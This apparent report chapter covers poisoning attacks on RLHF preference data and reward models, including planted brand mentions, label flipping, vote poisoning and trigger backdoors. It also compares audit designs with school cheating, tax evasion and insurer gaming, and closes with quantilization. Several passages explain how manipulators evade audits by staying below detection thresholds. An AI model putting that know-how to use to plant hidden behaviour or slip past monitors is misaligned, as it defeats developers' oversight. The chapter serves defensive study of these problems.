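Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested this kind of attack on two public preference datasets. One had about 349,000 pairs from Reddit. The other was HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with AI assistants, from which they used 44,000 pairs. They tried to make a language model mention each of six targets (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) either favourably or unfavourably, which made 24 attacks across the two datasets.

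The researchers added 3,500 poisoned pairs to the Reddit data (1% of the original size) and 2,000 to HH-RLHF (4.6%). Most of the pairs taught the reward model to prefer a reply that mentioned the target in the chosen tone. The planted replies closely resembled real ones. One was a Reddit user's long story about using ants to get rid of bedbugs, with a final line added about keeping the ants away from the Coca Cola.

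On clean test pairs, the poisoned reward models did as well as the unpoisoned ones. Their rankings matched people's choices 71.8% of the time on HH-RLHF, the same as before poisoning, and 72.7% on the Reddit data, compared with 72.6% before. But they scored a planted reply above the good reply it was based on 88% of the time on HH-RLHF, up from 22%, and 90% on the Reddit data, up from 65%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model on the preferred replies, including the planted ones, and put it through three rounds of best-of-32 training. At each stage they counted how often the top-ranked reply mentioned the target in the intended tone. The table shows their results averaged over the six targets.

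| Dataset and tone | After fine-tuning | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 10% | 57% | 95% | 99.8% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 1% | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| Reddit, favourable | 19% | 64% | 70% | 71% |
| Reddit, unfavourable | 6% | 11% | 12% | 13% |

An attack counted as successful if the rate kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks met both conditions. Results varied widely between attacks. Favourable mentions of Pfizer reached more than 99% on both datasets, while favourable mentions of Coca Cola on the Reddit data never rose above about 6%.

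Part of the gap between the two tones on HH-RLHF probably comes from the reward models. They scored the planted reply higher than the original 95% of the time for favourable mentions and 80% for unfavourable ones. That difference matters much more when a reply competes with 31 others than with one. Almost every successful attack had a reward model that reached at least 82.8% on this test. But on the Reddit data the figures were 91% and 89%, so the reward models can't explain most of the gap there. The language model also has to write the planted kind of reply often enough for the reward model to have one to select.

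The first stage was much weaker than a perfect attack would have been. About 2.3% of the HH-RLHF fine-tuning replies were planted. If the language model had written such replies at that rate and the reward model had always ranked them first, they would have come top on a little over half of the prompts. The actual figures were 10% and 1%.

### Hidden in the data, visible among the winners

An auditor reading the poisoned Reddit pairs at random would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted pair, and would then have to recognise it. By contrast, ten top-ranked replies from the favourable HH-RLHF attacks after the first round would contain about six mentions of the target on average. An auditor would easily notice that many mentions of the same soft drink across ten unrelated conversations.

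At first, selection concentrates the planted feature in the top-ranked replies, as the share claim predicts. Repeated training then spreads it to lower-scoring replies. By the third round of a successful attack on HH-RLHF, nearly every top-ranked reply contained the favourable mention. If lower-ranked replies contain it almost as often, a high score is no longer evidence of manipulation.

An attacker can also plant behavior that doesn't seem odd. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length, without making it noticeably less safe. They flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset about harmless answers, choosing pairs that would look unremarkable. The table compares their method with a clean model and with flipping the same number of suitable labels at random.

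| Measure | Clean | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

As a side effect, the attack raised the share of harmful answers by a third. But the reward model's accuracy barely changed, and an auditor who read the highest-scoring answers would notice only that they were rather long.

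### Smaller doses and ordinary users

Later attacks poisoned smaller shares of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that planted a hidden behaviour by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share. If that pattern holds, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% increases the effect about as much as raising it from 1% to 10%.

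Attackers who can only flip labels have less freedom. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that they must work with existing pairs, and that the effect of a flipped label on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict.

An attacker may not need access to the dataset if the developer trains on users' votes. In Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues' *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, but the model wrote every reply. The attacker got the model to produce a false claim some of the time and voted for it whenever it appeared. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the attacker relied on randomness in the model's answers and selected the ones they wanted.

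When 200 of 2,000 votes were poisoned, a small open model chose a false statement about an invented animal 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Each question had two options, so at 51% the model had gone from rejecting the claim to guessing. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. After training on datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 votes, the model never repeated the false facts or fake news, even when 40% of the votes were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and only had to be made more likely to use it. Hillel and colleagues also tried a different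 training method and call its effects comparable, but they report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger dataset didn't dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

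They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The results of Baumgärtner and colleagues are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, who didn't test reward models. The 2,000 poisoned pairs in HH-RLHF affected the reward models about as much as the 3,500 in the Reddit data, although the poisoned share was more than four times as large in HH-RLHF. This is only weak support because the two datasets differ in other ways.

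A trigger also changes where the manipulation appears. Without the trigger, a poisoned model behaves normally, so an auditor could read thousands of its highest-scoring answers and find nothing. Manipulation hidden in the training data is therefore visible in those answers only if it affects features that appear in everyday use.

### Defences and their limits

The most promising defence in *Best-of-Venom* was a reward model trained on separate, clean data. When it re-ranked replies from the poisoned language model after fine-tuning or the first round of training, it rarely chose one that mentioned the target, though some did. In later rounds, most replies mentioned the target, and it chose those too. A clean reward model can therefore stop selection from amplifying the poison, but only if the language model still writes clean replies. Baumgärtner and colleagues only re-ranked existing replies,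 so they didn't test training with the clean reward model from the start. They also tried a smaller reward model, which didn't reliably prevent the attack.

Filtering suspicious training pairs has worked less well. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs that their reward model fit worst. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell only from 73% to 65%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. A pair can be hard to fit because it is difficult rather than poisoned, and removing difficult safety examples may make the model less safe. *SAFER* proposes a finer filter, which identifies the features inside the reward model that drive its scores and uses them to pick out questionable pairs.

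More training on clean text can weaken a planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues kept training models that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack succeeded less and less often. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, in ways they couldn't explain.

A developer can also limit n, the number of candidates. In the example with 1% planted answers, cutting n from 64 to four lowers the attacker's success rate from 47% to 4%. But a smaller n gives up much of the benefit of best-of-n, and repeated rounds of training can bring the effect back.

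### How close these experiments are to deployed training

The models in these attacks are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion, and Hillel and colleagues used 7 billion. The near-constant number of poisoned documents suggests that size offers little protection. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the 250-document result doesn't prove an attacker could plant a behaviour as complex as data theft in a leading model.

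The experiments also gave attackers a lot of access. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole preference dataset. In *Best-of-Venom*, the developer used the same poisoned source for fine-tuning and for the reward model, then ran three rounds of training without reading the results. Attackers could more realistically poison the data through ordinary users' votes, since companies do train on them, but Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial systems may have.

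Deployed models go through further training stages after the poison enters, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their attacks would survive a realistic version of those stages. They call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

The most dramatic results would also be the easiest to catch, because users would complain almost immediately about a public assistant that praised Shell in every conversation. An attacker would do better to make the praise appear only when someone asks about energy companies, where it might pass for an ordinary opinion. Baumgärtner and colleagues left that selective attack to future work.

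## Should auditors start with the highest scores?

An auditor who can check only some of a system's outputs can pick them at random or target those that look suspicious. The simplest targeted audit starts with the highest score and works down.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs and time to check 1,000 of them. As in the first Bayes example, 1% are manipulated, honest scores follow N(0,1) and manipulated scores follow N(2,1). Assume for now that every check gives the right answer. A random audit finds about 10 of the 1,000 manipulated outputs. An audit of the 1,000 highest scores reaches down to a score of about 2.46 and finds about 320. Even the lowest-scoring output in this audit has a 16% chance of being manipulated. Checking the highest scores is therefore the best way to catch as many manipulated outputs as possible when the score is the only clue.

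That audit still misses two thirds of the manipulated outputs, and auditors can't tell from the 320 it finds how many remain. The random audit is better for estimating the total. Finding 10 manipulated outputs in 1,000 gives an estimate of 1% for the whole pool, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

The top audit also relies on manipulators not reacting to it. If they learn where the audit line falls and keep their scores just below it, the audit finds none of them, and the developer may be reassured by the clean result. Checking 100 candidates at random would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one manipulator.

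An audit that finds nothing has not necessarily failed. If the developer uses only the 1,000 outputs it audits, manipulators who stay below the cutoff to avoid the audit are not selected either. But if the developer selects outputs below the cutoff too, they can avoid the audit and still be selected. For example, a university that admits 100 applicants but checks only the top ten leaves 90 places open to cheats who will accept a lower rank.

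### Which gains survived in Chicago

Each spring, about 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Poor results could put a school on probation or send a child to summer school, and some teachers cheated by changing answer sheets or telling pupils the answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year.

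The school district retested about 100 classrooms a year with a different version of the test. It once chose nearly all of them at random, but later switched to auditing the top, choosing the classrooms with the largest gains since the previous year. These audits led to very little punishment.

In 2002, the district invited two economists, Jacob and Levitt, to help choose which classrooms to retest. They searched the answer sheets for signs of tampering, such as identical blocks of answers or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). They then picked some classrooms with suspicious answers, some with large gains but no suspicious answers, and some at random from the rest. The district retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original test and guarded the new answer sheets closely.

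The table shows the average gain over the previous year and how much scores then changed on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classrooms | Reading gain | Reading retest | Maths gain | Maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
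| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Maths gives the fairest test of whether a large gain is suspicious in itself, because one group of classrooms with suspicious answers and one without had gained almost the same amount. The suspicious group lost about a third of its gain, and the other lost about a ninth. In reading, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress, while the unsuspicious ones with large gains lost nothing.

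The comparison groups matter because scores might have fallen even without cheating. The retest didn't count towards anything, so pupils may have tried less hard, and unusually high scores tend to drop on a second test. Both explanations also apply to the honest classrooms, whose scores barely fell.

Among the 41 classrooms that Jacob and Levitt did not suspect, the size of the original gain had almost no relation to the change on the retest. A large gain was therefore weak grounds for suspicion once the answer sheets looked clean, though it could still have been informative before anyone checked them. Jacob and Levitt chose the 17 unsuspicious classrooms for their clean answers, so we can't tell from the results what share of all classrooms with large gains had cheated. Measuring that would have required retesting a random sample of those classrooms.

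The retest also found apparent cheating in classrooms that the old policy would have missed. The 21 classrooms with suspicious answers but no large gains had done only slightly better than the average classroom. On the retest, their scores fell by about 9 points in reading and 10 in maths, which left their pupils with only about half a year's progress. Cheating had apparently made a bad result look ordinary. This fits Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, which reports that cheating responded most to incentives in the lowest-performing classrooms.

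The most useful warning sign was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Classrooms in the most extreme 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more than others on the retest. Identical blocks of answers predicted a fall of only about 3 points, so an auditor who relied on them because they look more like cheating would have given them too much weight.

The district opened investigations into 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by an average of more than a year's progress. Jacob and Levitt had estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year, so an audit of 117 classrooms could not have caught them all.

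### Taxpayers with the most to hide

Income tax evasion lowers a person's rank by reported income instead of raising it, because evaders report less than they earned. An auditor who starts with the highest reported incomes therefore starts with people who have already declared a lot.

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, show how large this effect can be. They studied random audits of 105,167 US taxpayers for the years 2006 to 2013. People in the bottom tenth by reported income accounted for 21% of the unreported income that auditors found. When Guyton and colleagues added the missing income back and ranked everyone again, the bottom tenth accounted for only 1.4%. Similarly, about three-fifths of the unreported income found among the true top 1% belonged to people who had reported too little to appear in that group. (The study counts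 honest mistakes as evasion, so its figures cover more than manipulation.)

Even after this correction, the richest taxpayers looked more honest than most. Auditors found that the top 0.01% had failed to report only 0.6% of their true income, compared with 4–5% at most income levels. Guyton and colleagues argue that the audits missed much of what these people were hiding.

The IRS, the US tax agency, audited about 17% of the top 0.01% by reported income each year, mostly because it had some reason to expect a problem. These targeted audits alone found unpaid tax equal to at least 1.2% of what the whole group owed. The random audits implied that the whole group had evaded less than 0.05%.

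The US began a crackdown on offshore accounts in 2008, and many people then disclosed accounts for the first time. Auditors had already randomly audited 187 of these people but had noticed undeclared foreign accounts in fewer than five cases. Some of the others may have had innocent reasons for not declaring an account, but earlier research suggests that most people who came forward in this way had been evading tax.

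The audits also missed evasion inside pass-through businesses, which pay no corporate income tax because their owners pay tax on the profits. Auditors normally examined the owner's tax return but not the business's, and found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of their pass-through income. But when the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 businesses of one common type, it found that they had under-reported their profits by about 20%. The missed evasion matters most for the top 0.01%, who get nearly half their reported income from pass-through businesses.

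These failures came from checks that couldn't detect the evasion, not from random selection, which gave the auditors a fair sample. In the example with 100,000 outputs, a random audit whose checks miss every manipulated output will estimate the manipulation rate at zero, however many outputs it covers.

Guyton and colleagues estimate that the top 1%'s share of all unreported income rises from 11.4% to 33% when offshore and pass-through evasion are included. The share is 20.7% under their more conservative assumptions and 44.2% under their least conservative ones.

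### When more audits produce better hiding

To explain why hidden evasion concentrates among the rich, Guyton and colleagues model a taxpayer who can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect, for instance by setting up a shell company. The cost matters less to someone with a large income, so concealment becomes worth paying for above some income level. A higher audit rate makes concealment more attractive, provided audits can't uncover the concealed evasion.

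Suppose a taxpayer who gets caught has to repay the hidden tax plus an equal fine. Without concealment, the chance of getting caught equals the audit rate. A shell company costs $50,000 and cuts that chance to 1%. If the audit rate is 5%, the shell company saves the taxpayer an average of 8 cents per dollar of hidden tax, so it is worth buying for anyone hiding more than $625,000 in tax. If the audit rate is 17%, it saves an average of 32 cents per dollar and is worth buying above about $156,000.

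Guyton and colleagues prove that raising the detection rate only for unconcealed evasion leads to more concealment. Japanese construction firms seem to have reacted similarly after they learned from a letter what made their bids look suspicious. An audit that also detected concealed evasion would not have this effect.

The abstract of the original 2021 version, reproduced in Austaxpolicy's *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, lists high audit rates at the top among the causes of concealment. The 2025 version emphasizes the fixed cost more. Neither tests whether audits caused anyone to hide income better. Rich people have other reasons to own businesses with complicated structures, and auditors who didn't examine those businesses would have missed the income whether or not the owners were trying to avoid an audit.

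Better checks may be worth their cost. Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on auditing partnerships with complex ownership brings in $20, compared with $10 for simple partnerships.

### The dispute over the estimates

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued that the 2021 estimates of evasion at the top were too high. Their main objection concerned evasion that ordinary auditors miss but the most thorough ones find. They did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and pass-through evasion.

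Thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. The 2021 study therefore followed an official method that multiplies what auditors found by about three. Auten and Splinter pointed out that an auditor who finds a lot of evasion was probably thorough, so the result needs less scaling. In *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) replied that, by the same reasoning, a audit that finds little needs more scaling because the auditor may have missed a lot.

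In one illustrative case, one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the rest find a fifth of it. Together they find 28%, so the overall multiplier for converting detected evasion to total evasion is about 3.6. The right multiplier is 1 for taxpayers who met a thorough auditor and 5 for everyone else. Using 3.6 for everyone ranks some evaders too high and others too low, and the net effect on the top 1% depends on facts nobody has observed.

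This is a fair reply to the claim that the method must overstate evasion at the top. But when Reck and colleagues applied Auten and Splinter's scaling to their own data, the estimate for the top 1% fell. They accepted that the original method might overstate this part of the evasion at the very top, but still argued that even thorough auditors miss a lot there.

The 2021 version estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their true income. The main estimate in the 2025 version is about 17%, and other assumptions about offshore and business evasion give between 14% and 22%. For the richest 0.1%, the figure can change by about ten percentage points depending on how the evasion that only thorough auditors find is distributed.

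The argument has become part of a larger one about US inequality. In a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter agreed that audit data imply little change in the top 1%'s share of income when unreported income is included, but objected that his opponents' method raises that share. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, calculate that the treatment of evasion explains only 5% of the disagreement over how much the share rose between 1979 and 2019. It has more effect on estimates of the share's size.

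### Ranking insurers by how readily they game

Some auditors investigate organisations that each produce thousands of reports. For example, the US government pays some health insurers more for members with more diagnoses, which gives the insurers a reason to report illnesses their members don't have. A high diagnosis rate is a reason to investigate an insurer, but its members may really be sicker.

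Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, try to separate the two explanations. In their model, an insurer whose true diagnosis rate is d* chooses the reported rate d that maximises

R(d) − λ c(d − d*)

R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ (lambda) measures how reluctant the insurer is to game. In one of their examples, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice is then

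d = d* + 1/(2λ)

The first insurer has healthy members, with a true rate of 5%, and a low reluctance of 10. It adds 5 percentage points and reports 10%. The second has a true rate of 12% and a reluctance of 30, so it adds only 1.7 points and reports about 13.7%. An auditor who starts with the highest reported rate will investigate the second insurer first, even though the first inflated its rate more.

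Chang and colleagues prove that λ can't be calculated from reported rates without knowing the true rates. But an auditor can still rank insurers by λ if they estimate what each would report about the same members. If the first insurer had the second's members, it would report 17% instead of 13.7%, which shows that it games more. The auditor uses members' recorded characteristics to predict which diagnoses each insurer would give them, then compares the insurers in pairs.

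In simulated data, this method found the worst offenders with fewer audits than choosing insurers at random, by payment size, or by how unusual their data looked. In real data from Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, the ranking was correlated with how common for-profit healthcare providers were. Researchers suspect that profit motivates gaming, so the correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm that the insurers ranked worst were exaggerating.

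The method also depends on strong assumptions. The recorded characteristics have to be truthful and capture every difference in health that affects which insurer people choose. Insurers also have to serve overlapping kinds of people. If one insurer's doctors examine patients more carefully and find more real illness, the ranking will count the extra diagnoses as gaming. And because the ranking only compares insurers with each other, it can't show how much the worst one exaggerates.

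### Auditing AI outputs

An AI developer can make similar comparisons more easily, because a best-of-n system produces all its candidates for the same prompt. The developer must keep the losing answers, though, to see what the model writes before selection.

In the earlier example where a poisoned reward model picks the best of 64 answers, the planted feature appears in 47% of winners but about 0.3% of losers. Checking 100 winners and 100 losers would make the difference obvious. If the feature were almost as common among losers, replacing the reward model wouldn't be enough.

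Comparing each winner with its runner-up is a stricter test, since both answers scored well on the same prompt. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 beats the second best by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, so a much larger lead should be checked. But the runner-up can be manipulated too. In the planted-feature example, when the winner has the feature, the runner-up also has it 28% of the time, so the developer should include some randomly chosen losers in the comparison.

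The developer can also have a second judge score the winners again. Honest winners will usually get lower scores the second time because, like the top candidate in the exam, they were partly lucky the first time. Suppose the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and both judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. An honest winner among 64 answers gets about 2.6 from the first judge and 2.1 from the second. An answer whose 2.6 includes a two-point boost that fools only the first judge gets about 0.5 from the second. If the developer flags every winner that gets about 2.6 from the first judge and less than 1.3 from the second, it catches about 88% of the manipulated ones but also flags about 12% of the honest ones. A low second score is therefore a reason to read the answer carefully, but not enough to reject it.

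The second judge must not share the first judge's blind spots. Using several judges trained on the same poisoned data would repeat the tax auditors' mistake. The developer can test a judge by mixing in outputs known to be manipulated and counting how many it catches. For code, the best second judge may be a different test, such as the flipped inputs that exposed the ReLU program.

A developer who audits only the highest-scoring winners across all prompts could miss a manipulated answer that wins on nearly every prompt where it appears. If honest answers' scores follow N(0,1) on every prompt, a manipulated answer that scores 3 beats 63 honest answers about 92% of the time. But the top 1% of honest winners score above 3.6, so an audit of the top 1% of winning scores could miss the manipulated answer.

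Reserving some checks for random cases and for those just below the audit line helps close such gaps. The table shows how many manipulated outputs the developer finds among the same 100,000 outputs with 1,000 checks. In the last column, all the manipulators know where the line is and keep their scores below it by at most 0.1 points.

| How the developer uses 1,000 checks | Found if manipulators ignore the audit | Found if they stay just below the line |
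|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10 | 10 |
| The 1,000 highest scores | about 320 | 0 |
| The 700 highest, the next 100 and 200 at random | about 290 | about 84 |

The mixed audit loses about a tenth of the finds in the first case but avoids complete failure in the second. Manipulators could respond by moving further down, but each step lowers the score they were trying to raise. Keeping the line secret, as Clarivate does with its thresholds for citation counts, makes it harder for them to stay just below it. The random checks are still necessary because auditors need them to estimate how much manipulation there is in the whole pool.

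Training can have a similar effect on an ordinary language model, even if the model has no information about where the audit line is. If a developer penalises only the exploits that its audits catch, training may favour exploits that the audits miss. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure how well the other checks work.

### Choosing at random from the top

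The developer can also change the selection rule so that a rare manipulated answer is less likely to win. One way is quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The developer ranks the answers by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

If a fraction p of all answers are manipulated, and every one of them scores high enough to stay in, they make up p/q of the answers that remain. If some score too low, the share is smaller. The manipulated share of the chosen answers is therefore at most

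p / q

Suppose p is 0.01% and q is 1%. The developer draws 10,000 answers, one of which is manipulated on average, and picks at random from the best 100. The chance of picking a manipulated answer is at most 1%. If manipulated answers always outscored the others and the developer took the top answer, the chance would be 63%.

The drawback is that the developer usually passes over the best honest answer. The table is based on the assumptions that quality follows a bell curve and that honest answers get accurate scores. It shows quality in standard deviations above the average answer.

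| Selection rule | Highest possible manipulated share when p is 0.01% | Average quality of honest choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1% | 2.67 |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 10% | 3.37 |
| Best of 100 | 1% | 2.51 |
| Best of 10,000 | 63% | 3.85 |

Choosing at random from the top 1% thus gives up about 1.2 standard deviations of quality compared with best-of-10,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how bad manipulated answers are. If they win best-of-10,000 whenever they appear and are no better than an average answer, best-of-10,000 averages 1.4 in quality, compared with at least 2.6 for the random choice. If p were below about 0.004%, best-of-10,000 would do better on average, unless the manipulated answers did serious harm.

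Neither best-of-100 nor a random choice from the top 1% can make any answer more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw. Best-of-100 gives slightly lower quality but needs far fewer draws. Drawing fewer candidates may be more practical for many developers.

The cap on quantilization holds however bad the scoring is, even if a poisoned reward model does the ranking, but it depends on p. If poisoned training has raised p to 1%, picking from the top 1% guarantees no protection, since every answer in that group could be manipulated. The developer needs to estimate p by checking a random sample of all the candidates, because p is the rate before selection and an audit of the winners can't measure it. If p is 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 accurate checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one manipulated answer.

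Quantilization gives every answer above the cutoff the same chance of selection, so a manipulator gains nothing by scoring any higher. Auditors should therefore check selected answers from the whole top fraction, including those just above the cutoff.
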